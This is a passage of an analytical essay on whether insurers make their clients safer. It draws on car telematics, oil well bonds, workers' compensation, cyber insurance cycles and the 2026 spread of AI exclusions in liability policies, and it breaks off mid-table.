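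Competition limited the insurer's ability to draw more drivers into its monitoring program by raising prices for everyone else, because some of those customers would have left for cheaper rivals. In Jin and Vasserman's model, if the insurer had to share its monitoring data with competitors, it would gain less from collecting the data, so it would offer weaker rewards and monitor fewer drivers.

All 22 states required drivers to carry liability insurance, but the tracking device was optional. The average driver made a liability claim about once in ten years, but an insurer with so many customers sees enough claims to set prices. The insurer supplied the data, and the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, helped fund the research. The right to publish did not depend on the results.

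An insurer that could read the activity logs of a client's AI agents might be able to reward careful use in a similar way. But clients would have to be willing to share those logs, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that even being tracked in a car bothered the average customer as much as losing $93.

### Oil drillers who could walk away

A driller must plug wells it no longer uses so that oil and salty water don't escape. But a small driller can go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan well". In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond or similar guarantee when renewing its annual license, starting in March 2002. With a bond, another company promises to pay the state if the driller doesn't clean up.

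*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the price of a bond depended on the driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. Bonds also create less moral hazard than ordinary insurance, because the issuer can usually recover any payout from the driller.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms produced less after the change and did much less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Large firms barely changed their behavior, which fits the judgment-proof theory well because they already had enough assets to lose.

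Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that 28 percent of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left in both years. The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. Boomhower estimated a drop of 51 percent after using neighboring Louisiana to account for industry-wide trends. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because blowouts are rare and the two states keep their records differently.

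Some of the improvement came from better practices and some from drillers with the worst records leaving. Society benefits either way if the firms that left had survived only by making others pay for their cleanup. But a bond requirement can also drive out careful small firms. In 2003, supporters of a bill to change the law said many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

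The bonds are also small compared with the cost they are meant to cover. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 or more wells has to post $250,000, while plugging a typical abandoned well costs between $20,000 and $40,000. A company that abandons 100 wells costing $30,000 each to plug could leave the state with a bill of $2.75 million after the bond is spent. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost in 11 of 13 states, and recommends adjusting them for factors that affect the cost, such as a well's depth.

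By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37 percent more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*, 2026). One reason may be that owners sell aging wells to firms with little to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that firms are less likely to plug wells that have changed hands.

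Texas required drillers to have cover, and drillers abandoned wells often enough for the companies issuing bonds to judge the risk. Those companies could also look up a driller's finances and history of violations. The amount of cover mattered too, because a company that sells a $250,000 bond has no financial reason to care about cleanup costs above that amount.

### Premiums that follow past injuries

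In most of the United States, employers have to buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries on the job. Insurers can inspect workplaces, but they also use "experience rating", under which employers with fewer past claims pay less. This rewards any precaution that reduces claims, including those an inspector would never notice.

A small employer's record is mostly luck, though. A workshop with ten employees may go five years without an injury even if its machines are dangerous. Insurers therefore blend an employer's own record with the average for similar firms:

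premium = *w* × (premium based on the firm's own record) + (1 − *w*) × (premium for the average firm)

where *w* is the weight that the insurer gives to the firm's own record, between 0 and 1. If the company with the $40,000 safeguard got a weight of 0.3, its premium would eventually fall by about $23,000 instead of $77,000, and the safeguard would lose money. The weight would have to be at least 0.52 for the company to break even. Even then, the full discount would arrive only after several years of good results, which is a long time for a startup to wait.

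Studies of these premiums disagree. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review, describes two earlier reviews with favorable results. One found that financial incentives from insurers reduced injury rates, and the other found moderate evidence that experience rating did. The 2022 review itself found no clear evidence of an effect, but it left out some of the studies the earlier reviews had used.

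Recorded injuries can also fall without workplaces becoming safer. An employer that talks half of its injured workers out of filing claims gets the same discount as one that prevents half of the injuries. Gas station owners were similarly tempted to hide leaks, but inspectors and soil tests could expose them. Since AI companies do not have to report most incidents, an insurer that priced AI risks on past claims might reward companies for not reporting incidents as much as for preventing them.

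### When cover made people less careful

Car insurance is a well-known example of moral hazard, in which people take less care because they are insured. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. In that period many states made car insurance compulsory, and some adopted "no-fault" laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurer and have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

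Cohen and Dehejia conclude that more auto insurance led to more traffic deaths. Comparing death rates between states with more and fewer insured drivers would be misleading, because a rise in accidents could itself lead more people to buy insurance. They therefore used instrumental variables, a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of insurance on accidents. They also estimate that no-fault laws increased deaths by about 6 percent, although *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER, gives about 10 percent.

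*On the Road Again*, a later study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found higher traffic death rates where states had raised the minimum insurance cover required by law. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that some drivers take less care when their insurer would pay for more of the damage.

Car insurers do charge more after an accident, but the increase is small compared with the damage, which may explain these findings. In Jin and Vasserman's data, the average liability premium was $380 for six months, and drivers who had made a claim paid 10 to 50 percent more. A driver who pays 30 percent more for three years pays an extra $684, about a fifth of the roughly $3,300 that the average liability claim cost the insurer. An uninsured driver with savings would have paid the full cost.

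The studies of car insurance are consistent with each other. Ordinary insurance can make drivers less careful, and monitoring by the insurer can restore some of that care. Most of these states required liability cover, and accidents were frequent enough for insurers to price the risk, but without a tracking device they could not see how anyone drove.

There is similar evidence from pollution insurance in China. Chen and colleagues found in *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (2022) that firms' environmental performance got worse after they bought pollution liability insurance. China began piloting compulsory cover for some heavily polluting industries in 2013, while the rest of the market remained voluntary. Serious pollution accidents are much rarer than car crashes, and insurers new to this market had few past claims to learn from. They could ask to inspect a factory, but tracking its pollution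 from day to day is much harder than checking the age of a fuel tank.

### Testing cars instead of drivers

Insurers can also try to make a product safer for everyone. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys new cars, crashes them and publishes the results. Since 1995 it has rated cars on a four-step scale from good to poor. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 luxury cars tested got one of the top two ratings, and carmakers then redesigned many models to do better.

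One insurer would have little reason to fund a testing program alone. Suppose the program costs $10 million and saves insurers $30 million in claims. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save $6 million in claims, $4 million less than it spent, while its competitors would benefit without paying. If all the insurers share the cost, each gains.

Insurers' gain from safer cars may not last, because competition eventually turns lower claims into lower premiums. At a loss ratio of 65 percent, $30 million less in claims means about $46 million less in premiums, which leaves insurers $16 million less to cover expenses and profits. Once premiums have fallen, most of the benefit goes to customers. An industry institute with a long-term budget can continue its work anyway.

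The institute's ratings put pressure on carmakers through car buyers, not through the carmakers' own insurance premiums. No law requires a carmaker to get a good rating, although cars must meet federal safety standards. Insurers have a lot of data on crashes, and the institute can buy a car and inspect it without the carmaker's permission.

The institute itself estimates that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test are 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Careful drivers may be more likely to choose highly rated cars, so the cars' design may not explain the whole difference. The institute first tested how well cars protect the people inside them, who decide what to buy. It started rating how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians only in 2019.

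### Inspecting nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the liability cover that federal law requires nuclear power plants to carry. Its engineers inspect the plants and recommend improvements, and their assessment affects the premium. A plant can therefore pay less for being well run even if no plant has had an accident.

The pool needs inspections because serious accidents are too rare for it to learn much from claims. Its largest loss was about $71 million in compensation and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, they would average one such accident per decade. It would then take many decades to tell from accidents alone whether a new precaution had halved the risk. The pool therefore has to base premiums on engineers' judgment about what makes a plant safe.

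Trout, who has ties to an AI insurance company, argues that insurers can do the most good with rare catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers and courts do so little to prevent them. That is plausible in theory, but the best measurements of insurers' influence come from leaks and crashes, which are common. Nuclear plants are insured against rare catastrophes, but nobody can tell how much safety the insurers added, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every plant and stations its own inspectors there.

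Unlike most insurers, the nuclear insurance pool has no competitors for this cover in the United States, so a plant operator who dislikes an inspector's recommendations can't switch to a more lenient insurer.

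## What happens to insurers' safety requirements when they compete on price?

Insurers can compete for clients by charging less or by demanding fewer precautions. They compete harder in a soft market, when cover is cheap and plentiful, than in a hard market, when it is expensive and scarce. Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures, has been through both since 2019. It is also the best precedent for AI insurance, because in both fields the technology changes quickly and insurers struggle to see how careful their clients are.

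### How the insurance cycle works

An insurer has to hold capital, money set aside in case claims exceed premiums. The more capital it has, the more cover it can safely sell. After several profitable years, insurers have plenty of capital and investors start new insurers, so they all cut prices to win clients. They also loosen their conditions, for example by lowering deductibles (the part of each claim that the client pays) or asking fewer questions. This can continue for years, because an insurer collects the premium long before it knows what the claims will cost. Eventually large losses use up some of the capital. The remaining insurers have to sell less cover, so they can raise prices and be choosy about clients. Profits then recover and attract new capital.

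A modest loss of capital can cause a large jump in insurance prices. Suppose each dollar of capital supports $10 of cover, so insurers with $50 billion can sell $500 billion of cover. If they lose $10 billion, they can sell only $400 billion. Companies are reluctant to go without insurance, so suppose a 10 percent price rise makes them buy only about 3 percent less. The price then has to roughly double for demand to fall by a fifth, to $400 billion.

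Falling prices also shrink the financial reward for adopting safeguards. If a $40,000 safeguard takes $77,000 off a company's premium and all premiums then fall by 30 percent, the discount drops to $54,000. The safeguard still pays for itself until premiums have fallen by about 48 percent. Falling prices probably do more damage if insurers stop checking whether their clients have the safeguard.

Trout expects insurers to do less to prevent losses in soft markets, when they are under pressure to underprice. In hard markets they have more money and more power over clients. Trout also expects smaller swings where few insurers compete, and gives nuclear insurance as an example.

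### The liability crisis of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s, many American companies, towns and professionals suddenly struggled to buy liability insurance. Total premiums for general liability insurance, which covers most accidents a business might cause, rose from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to about $19 billion in 1986. Many buyers got less coverage for their money, and some day-care centers and midwives could not get any.

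Falling interest rates explain part of the increase, because insurers invest premiums until they pay claims. An insurer that expects to pay $100 in five years needs $57 today if it earns 12 percent a year, but $71 if it earns 7 percent. Rates fell by roughly that much between 1984 and 1986, which would justify raising prices by about a quarter. The law professor George Priest blamed courts for making businesses liable for more kinds of harm, but courts had been doing so for years before prices jumped.

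In separate 1994 articles, the economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron explained such jumps by shortages of capital. Insurers find it expensive to raise new money after a bad year, partly because investors suspect that old policies will produce further losses. They rebuild their capital from profits instead, which keeps prices high for several years. This theory fits the earlier decades better than the crisis, when American insurers were not obviously short of capital. Winter suggested that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, might have been short of it.

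A 1994 article by Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon, *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, considers two reasons why, before the crisis, some insurers might have charged less than their policies would cost them. Inexperienced insurers may underestimate future claims, and those that underestimate most attract the most clients. Others may knowingly charge too little because their owners have little to lose if the insurer fails. Their clients may not mind, since state guaranty funds pay some of a failed insurer's claims. More careful insurers then have to match these prices or lose business. Harrington and Danzon compared individual insurers and found some evidence that the second reason contributed to the low prices.

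Both explanations can be right, because years of underpricing can cause the losses that use up capital. But they have different consequences for safety. When capital is short, insurers can reserve their limited cover for careful clients, whereas underpricing lets a few reckless insurers pressure the others to loosen their requirements.

Insurers can also respond to losses without making anyone safer. In 1986, the American insurance industry introduced a standard liability policy that excluded nearly all pollution. The exclusion protected insurers from pollution claims, but a factory that lost its cover did not necessarily pollute less.

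### Who benefits when an insurer prevents losses?

Suppose an insurer spends $120,000 to make a client's computers more secure, and this cuts the client's expected claims by $50,000 a year. If the client stays for five years at the same premium, the insurer saves $250,000 in claims. But most business policies last only a year. When the policy comes up for renewal, a competitor that spent nothing on security can offer the client a lower price. The first insurer has to match it or lose the client. Either way, it keeps only the first year's savings and is $70,000 worse off.

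Trout credits this argument to the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, and adds that a client may also drop its insurance once it feels safer. But the savings go to the client, which could pay for the security work itself if insurers can verify the result and lower its premium. Research into which precautions work is harder to fund unless insurers share the cost, as car insurers do with crash tests.

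A monopoly insurer keeps more of the savings because no competitor can take its clients. In 19 of Switzerland's 26 cantons, a single public insurer covers nearly all buildings against fire and natural disasters, while private insurers compete in the others. Trout cites a comparison by the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner as evidence that monopolies spend more on prevention. But building owners in those 19 cantons must by law buy the insurance, and many of the public insurers also help enforce fire safety rules. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a private monopoly would do without government backing.

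An insurer with a monopoly over an industry may also prefer undemanding standards, because under negligence law a company that follows good industry practice usually owes no damages. The insurer would gain from bringing the worst companies up to the usual standard, but research that raised the standard could expose all its other clients to lawsuits. Trout sees this as a reason to combine insurance with strict liability.

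Competition can also reward insurers that are good at telling careful clients from careless ones. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of careful clients, who each cost it $40,000 a year in claims, and careless ones, who each cost it $120,000. If it can't tell them apart and aims to pay out 65 percent of premiums in claims, it charges everyone about $123,000. A competitor that can tell them apart offers the careful clients cover for $80,000, and they switch. The first insurer is left with clients who cost $120,000 each and pay $123,000, and the difference is too small to cover its expenses. To keep its 65 percent target, it has to charge them about $185,000, which gives them a strong reason to become more careful.

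Tom Draper is UK managing director of Coalition, a cyber insurer that scans its clients for weaknesses. He told Dyson (2026) that insurers choosing clients have to scan for vulnerabilities as attackers do, or their losses will rise. Coalition benefits from this argument, but the logic is sound. An insurer can scan a company's public-facing systems without much help from the company, whereas an intrusive audit may send the client to a competitor. Competition is therefore more likely to encourage checks that demand little of clients than thorough ones.

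### Cyber insurance prices since 2019

Cyber insurance grew out of a legal requirement. In 2002, California passed the first US law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their data, and customers began to sue. Insurers responded by covering the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put a breached company's average legal bill at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people.

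Insurers later added coverage for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. A surge of claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many clients. Insurers also began to insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

Marsh, an insurance broker, publishes an index of what its clients pay. S&P Global (2025) summarizes it as a sharp rise in 2020 and 2021, slower increases in 2022 and early 2023, and a fall in every quarter since. These are some of the main readings:

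| Quarter | Cyber insurance prices compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Up 130% in the US |
| Late 2022 | Up 28% in the US |
| July–September 2023 | First in the run of global falls |
| October–December 2025 | Down 7% globally and 3% in the US |
| January–March 2026 | Nearly flat in the US |
| July–September 2026 | Down 4% globally and flat in the US |

The figures for late 2025 come from *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026), and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026). The latest fall in global rates was the 13th in a row.

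Each reading compares prices with the same quarter a year before, so the 13 falls overlap and can't be added up. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) reports that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry association, puts the decline at 13 percent in 2025 and about 5 percent so far in 2026. Together, those falls would leave prices about 17 percent lower than at the start of 2025. A premium that had tripled would have to fall by two thirds to return to its old level. A Marsh executive told Dyson in mid-2026 that prices were still higher than before 2019.

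Dyson reports that UK prices fell by an average of 7 percent, but by 19 percent for companies with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion. The Marsh executive said colleagues had described the market as "a bit of a bloodbath". Marsh makes money by arranging insurance and advising clients, so it has reason to advertise falling prices, but the regulators' figures show the same trend.

The causes match the theory of the cycle. Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 4% in Q3 2025* (2025) attributes the fall in prices across business insurance to competition, cheaper reinsurance and more capital. New firms also entered cyber insurance, though Dyson reports that fewer were entering by mid-2026.

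Cyber insurers' losses have begun to rise as prices fall. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, calls the market "the inverse of the 2021 hard market". *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the loss ratio rose from 48.7 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025. US insurers received 20 percent more claims in 2025 than in 2024.

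The number of policies grew by 33 percent, so the 20 percent rise in claims doesn't mean the average client became 20 percent riskier. If the two counts cover the same insurers, claims per policy fell by about 10 percent, though some of the new policies may have been small ones that rarely lead to claims. Premiums from US insurers grew by only 5.3 percent, so insurers collected about a fifth less per policy. Lower prices and smaller policies can therefore raise the loss ratio even when claims per policy are falling.

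### Did insurers drop their security requirements?

Insurers have offered more generous cover as prices have fallen. Hemenway reports that buyers of business insurance generally got better terms, higher limits and lower deductibles in the third quarter of 2026. A manager at the insurer Markel told Dyson that cyber cover was "broader than ever". For instance, after a 2025 cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, insurers developed cover for small suppliers that lose business when a major customer has to stop work.

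Generous cover can make insured companies less careful even if insurers keep the same security requirements. But terms may have improved less than they seem to have. Snape (2026), in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, warns that low premiums may hide exclusions and lower limits for companies that depend on outside technology.

Cyber insurers' security requirements seem to have held up better than their prices. S&P Global Ratings judges in *Soft Market, Hard Reality* that insurers have generally kept enforcing strong cybersecurity requirements, and that this helps explain why they remain profitable. It also describes insurers withdrawing from loss-making parts of the market or tightening their terms there. The head of cyber at Axa XL's UK business told Dyson that her company still turns down clients when the price is too low.

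This evidence is not very strong. S&P Global Ratings assesses insurers' finances and is paid by many of the companies it rates. It gives no figures for how many applicants insurers turn away over poor security, and insurers have an interest in sounding disciplined. Axa XL's example is about refusing business because the price is too low, not because the client is unsafe.

Even if insurers have not relaxed their requirements, one that was demanding in 2021 could protect companies much less in 2026. Sanjose (2026), in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, reports that ransomware gangs have changed how they get into companies, while insurers' forms have not kept up.

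Reinsurance could weaken or strengthen the requirements. Cyber insurers pass much of their risk to reinsurers, often by giving them a fixed share of both premiums and claims. Suppose a security check costs an insurer $10,000 and prevents $15,000 in claims. An insurer that has passed on half its risk saves only $7,500 and loses money on the check. The reinsurer also saves $7,500, so it would benefit from making the insurer do such checks or helping to pay for them. S&P Global Ratings expects reinsurers to be central to keeping the market disciplined, because they influence both prices and underwriting standards.

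### Have the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 raised prices?

Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Meredith Schnur, Marsh's head of cyber for the US and Canada, says that AI played a part in a significant number of them (Insurance Journal, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*, 2026). AI helps attackers find old weaknesses much faster, including software that a company never updated. Two fortnights are a small sample, and Schnur's view of AI's role is a judgment, but there is similar evidence from Japan, where the largest property insurers have seen a sharp jump in cyber claims (Sano, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*, 2026).

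The companies that help victims recover are also struggling. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that an executive at the Israeli firm Sygnia realized the firm had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on October 29. Many cyber policies include help with recovery, and each attack is likely to cost more if victims have to wait for it.

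The attacks had not visibly raised average prices by early December. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found on October 6 that warnings from the head of JPMorgan Chase had not yet affected cyber insurance rates. US prices had stopped falling by then, but the October attacks cannot have caused this because prices were already close to flat at the start of the year. Marsh's latest data cover only July to September. Since most policies last a year, many clients will not get a new price until well into 2027.

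Some forecasters expect the market to grow faster. GlobalData, a research company, predicts that global cyber premiums will rise by 10 percent in 2027, while the reinsurer Swiss Re's projections imply about 4 percent. Both figures are for total premiums, which also rise when more companies buy insurance, so neither is a forecast of prices.

How much prices rise will depend on how many of the extra incidents lead to insured losses. If premiums stayed the same, a 20 percent rise in claims costs would raise a loss ratio of 53 percent to about 64 percent. A doubling would raise it to 106 percent, and insurers would lose money even before paying their staff. But some attacks cause little damage, and many victims have no insurance. That partly explains why the big attacks of 2025, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, did not push up prices. Swiss Re estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of small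 and medium-sized businesses have cyber insurance. Insurers can't impose security requirements on the rest, and have little financial reason to respond when hackers attack them.

In mid-2026, before the autumn attacks, S&P Global Ratings considered gradual price increases more likely than a sudden correction, in which insurers would raise prices sharply and tighten their standards. David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that any increases would depend on each client's own risk, but he also described insurers raising prices for industries that suffer more attacks. A careful manufacturer would then pay more because criminals had targeted other manufacturers.

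### Did cyber insurers make their clients safer?

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department hoped insurers would use claims data to learn which precautions worked and reward clients for adopting them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, while government might take years to pass one rule. Supporters of AI insurance now make much the same argument.

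Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this plan failed. Insurers lacked good data because companies did not have to report most attacks and hackers kept changing their methods. Even an insurer's own claims were less informative than they should have been. The lawyers insurers sent to help clients after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use that information against the clients in court.

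Insurers also relied on questionnaires that missed important details. A company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Insurers avoided more thorough checks, which cost money and might have driven clients to competitors. Since they could not tell which clients were careful, most set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry. A company that improved its security often got no discount, which suggested that its insurer placed little value on the improvement.

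A 2022 dispute shows the weakness of questionnaires. The insurer Travelers had sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said the company had used it only for its firewall and asked a court to cancel the policy, and the company agreed. Fear of losing cover may make other clients answer more honestly, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

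*AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that insurers have repeatedly set the wrong prices because they do not know what causes serious losses. CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security controls.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. Some now scan clients' systems continuously, and partnerships with large cloud providers give them information they once had to request from clients. Insurers have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches computers for signs of a break-in. Trout did this research before joining AIUC.

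Scanning addresses the complaint about questionnaires, though it can miss weaknesses inside a company's network. The agreement on basic controls matters too, because an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks them even if it can't calculate the right discount. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but technology companies and regulators were also promoting it, so it is hard to say how many companies adopted it because of their insurer.

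There is some evidence that the required controls reduce claims. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that systematically locked down their computers' settings were five to six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication made a smaller difference, about 1.4 times, and only when companies used it for all their important systems. Companies with good controls may also be more careful in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. Marsh also sells cybersecurity advice, so it has a commercial interest in finding that controls work.

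According to the insurer Chubb, large US businesses made 34 percent fewer cyber claims in 2025, but the average cost of a claim more than doubled, to over $4.4 million, so the expected cost per business rose by at least 32 percent. Better security may have stopped many ordinary attacks while doing less against the most damaging ones.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk well enough overall. But an insurer can become profitable without making anyone safer. If it pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums and then doubles its prices, its loss ratio falls from 70 to 35 percent, even if its clients suffer as many attacks as before. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent, but they doubt that it improves security.

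Finally, Trout argues that even crude pricing can discourage risky activity. If a premium rises with the scale of a company's operations, expanding costs more, even when the insurer can't tell how careful the company is. This could slow AI companies that are deploying systems too quickly. The size of the effect depends on the price, and cyber insurance is cheap. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the maximum payout, so $10 million of cover would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 a year. A company that expects to earn millions from a new product is unlikely to delay it over a bill of that size.

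## Are insurers setting safety standards for AI?

Cyber insurers at least ask their clients about security. But when AI causes a loss, the insurer that pays often never asked about AI, because it wrote its policies before most businesses used the technology.

### Silent cover

A typical business buys several kinds of insurance. General liability insurance pays for injuries, damaged property and defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called "errors and omissions", pays for bad advice and faulty work. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when someone sues the managers. Many of these policies do not mention AI but may still cover losses it causes, which insurers call silent cover. For example, if an accounting firm's chatbot gives a client ruinous tax advice, the firm's insurer may have to pay, even though it did not allow for such claims when it set the premium.

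AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent," meaning that it falls under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Most of it is in cyber, general liability, directors' and officers', and technology errors and omissions policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write AIUC's study, along with people from insurers and brokers. But AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if silent cover looks dangerous. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

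John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lawsuits have grown faster. A widely quoted count by Testudo, which sells AI insurance, shows that the number of US lawsuits involving generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The count is cumulative, according to CSIS, so it could only rise, and it starts in a year when hardly any businesses used generative AI.

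Silent cover, meaning insurance that neither mentions nor excludes AI, does not reward a company for being careful, just as the flat-rate fund that once insured Michigan's fuel tanks did not. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

### Permission to exclude AI

In January 2026, American insurers got a ready-made way to drop this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording behind most American general liability policies. It introduced three optional exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

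| ISO form | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a firm's products and completed work |

These forms could remove a lot of coverage. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. If an engineer asks a chatbot to check a calculation for a balcony that later collapses, the insurer could argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI, and the engineer could reply that a person approved the design. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how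 courts will read the exclusions.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' and officers' policies. It applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a company could therefore lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, including AIG, Tokio Marine and Great American. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have also filed. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

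The 80 percent is a share of requests, not of insurers or policies. A large group can own many insurance companies and file in many states, so a few groups could account for much of the total. An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may also decide not to apply it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

There seems to be no public count of how many policies renewed in 2026 exclude AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Each state regulator sees only the filings in its own state, and CSIS says that no institution has combined them. Also, a company that renewed a one-year policy in December 2025 could not have the ISO exclusions added until December 2026.

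The evidence from the autumn is mixed. In September, most insurers still had no wording on AI in their policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). A month later, brokers were warning clients that AI exclusions were spreading (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). The law firm Fenwick adds that a renewal can narrow AI cover through new definitions or application questions, even without a recognizable AI exclusion.

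Other insurers cover AI losses but cap what they will pay. Agent Insured, an anonymous website and so a weak source, reports that some Beazley and QBE cyber policies set the cap at about 10 percent of the total limit. Under such a policy, a client with $10 million of cover would get at most about $1 million for an AI loss.

CSIS illustrates insurers' retreat from AI risks with a table of 14 kinds of AI loss and 8 kinds of insurance, in which about 80 percent of the combinations have no cover. But the table is based on one the broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its exclusions, so it can't show what insurers have withdrawn since. Many of the gaps are also normal because different policies cover different losses, and employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent infringement.

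Competition gives insurers a reason not to exclude AI from their policies. McMullin expects broad exclusions to make policies less attractive, because AI is now part of nearly every business operation. With business insurance prices falling, an insurer that excludes AI may lose clients to one whose policy doesn't mention it.

AI is also hard to separate from everything else a company does. An insurer can exclude ransomware attacks from a policy because each is a distinct event, but AI's output becomes part of the company's own advice, hiring decisions and letters, as Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* explains. Marsh makes a similar argument against broad exclusions. As a broker, it has a commercial reason to want them narrow, but separating out AI is still difficult in practice.

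### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers have plenty of potential customers for AI cover. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry body, commissioned a survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance in six countries. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and that over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The paper calls this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advises caution.

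Demand for insurance was strongest among companies that used AI most often or had already suffered severe failures. Those companies may also be the most expensive to insure, a problem known as adverse selection.

To judge whether insurers can cover these risks, Jia and colleagues used nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982:

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
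|---|---|---|
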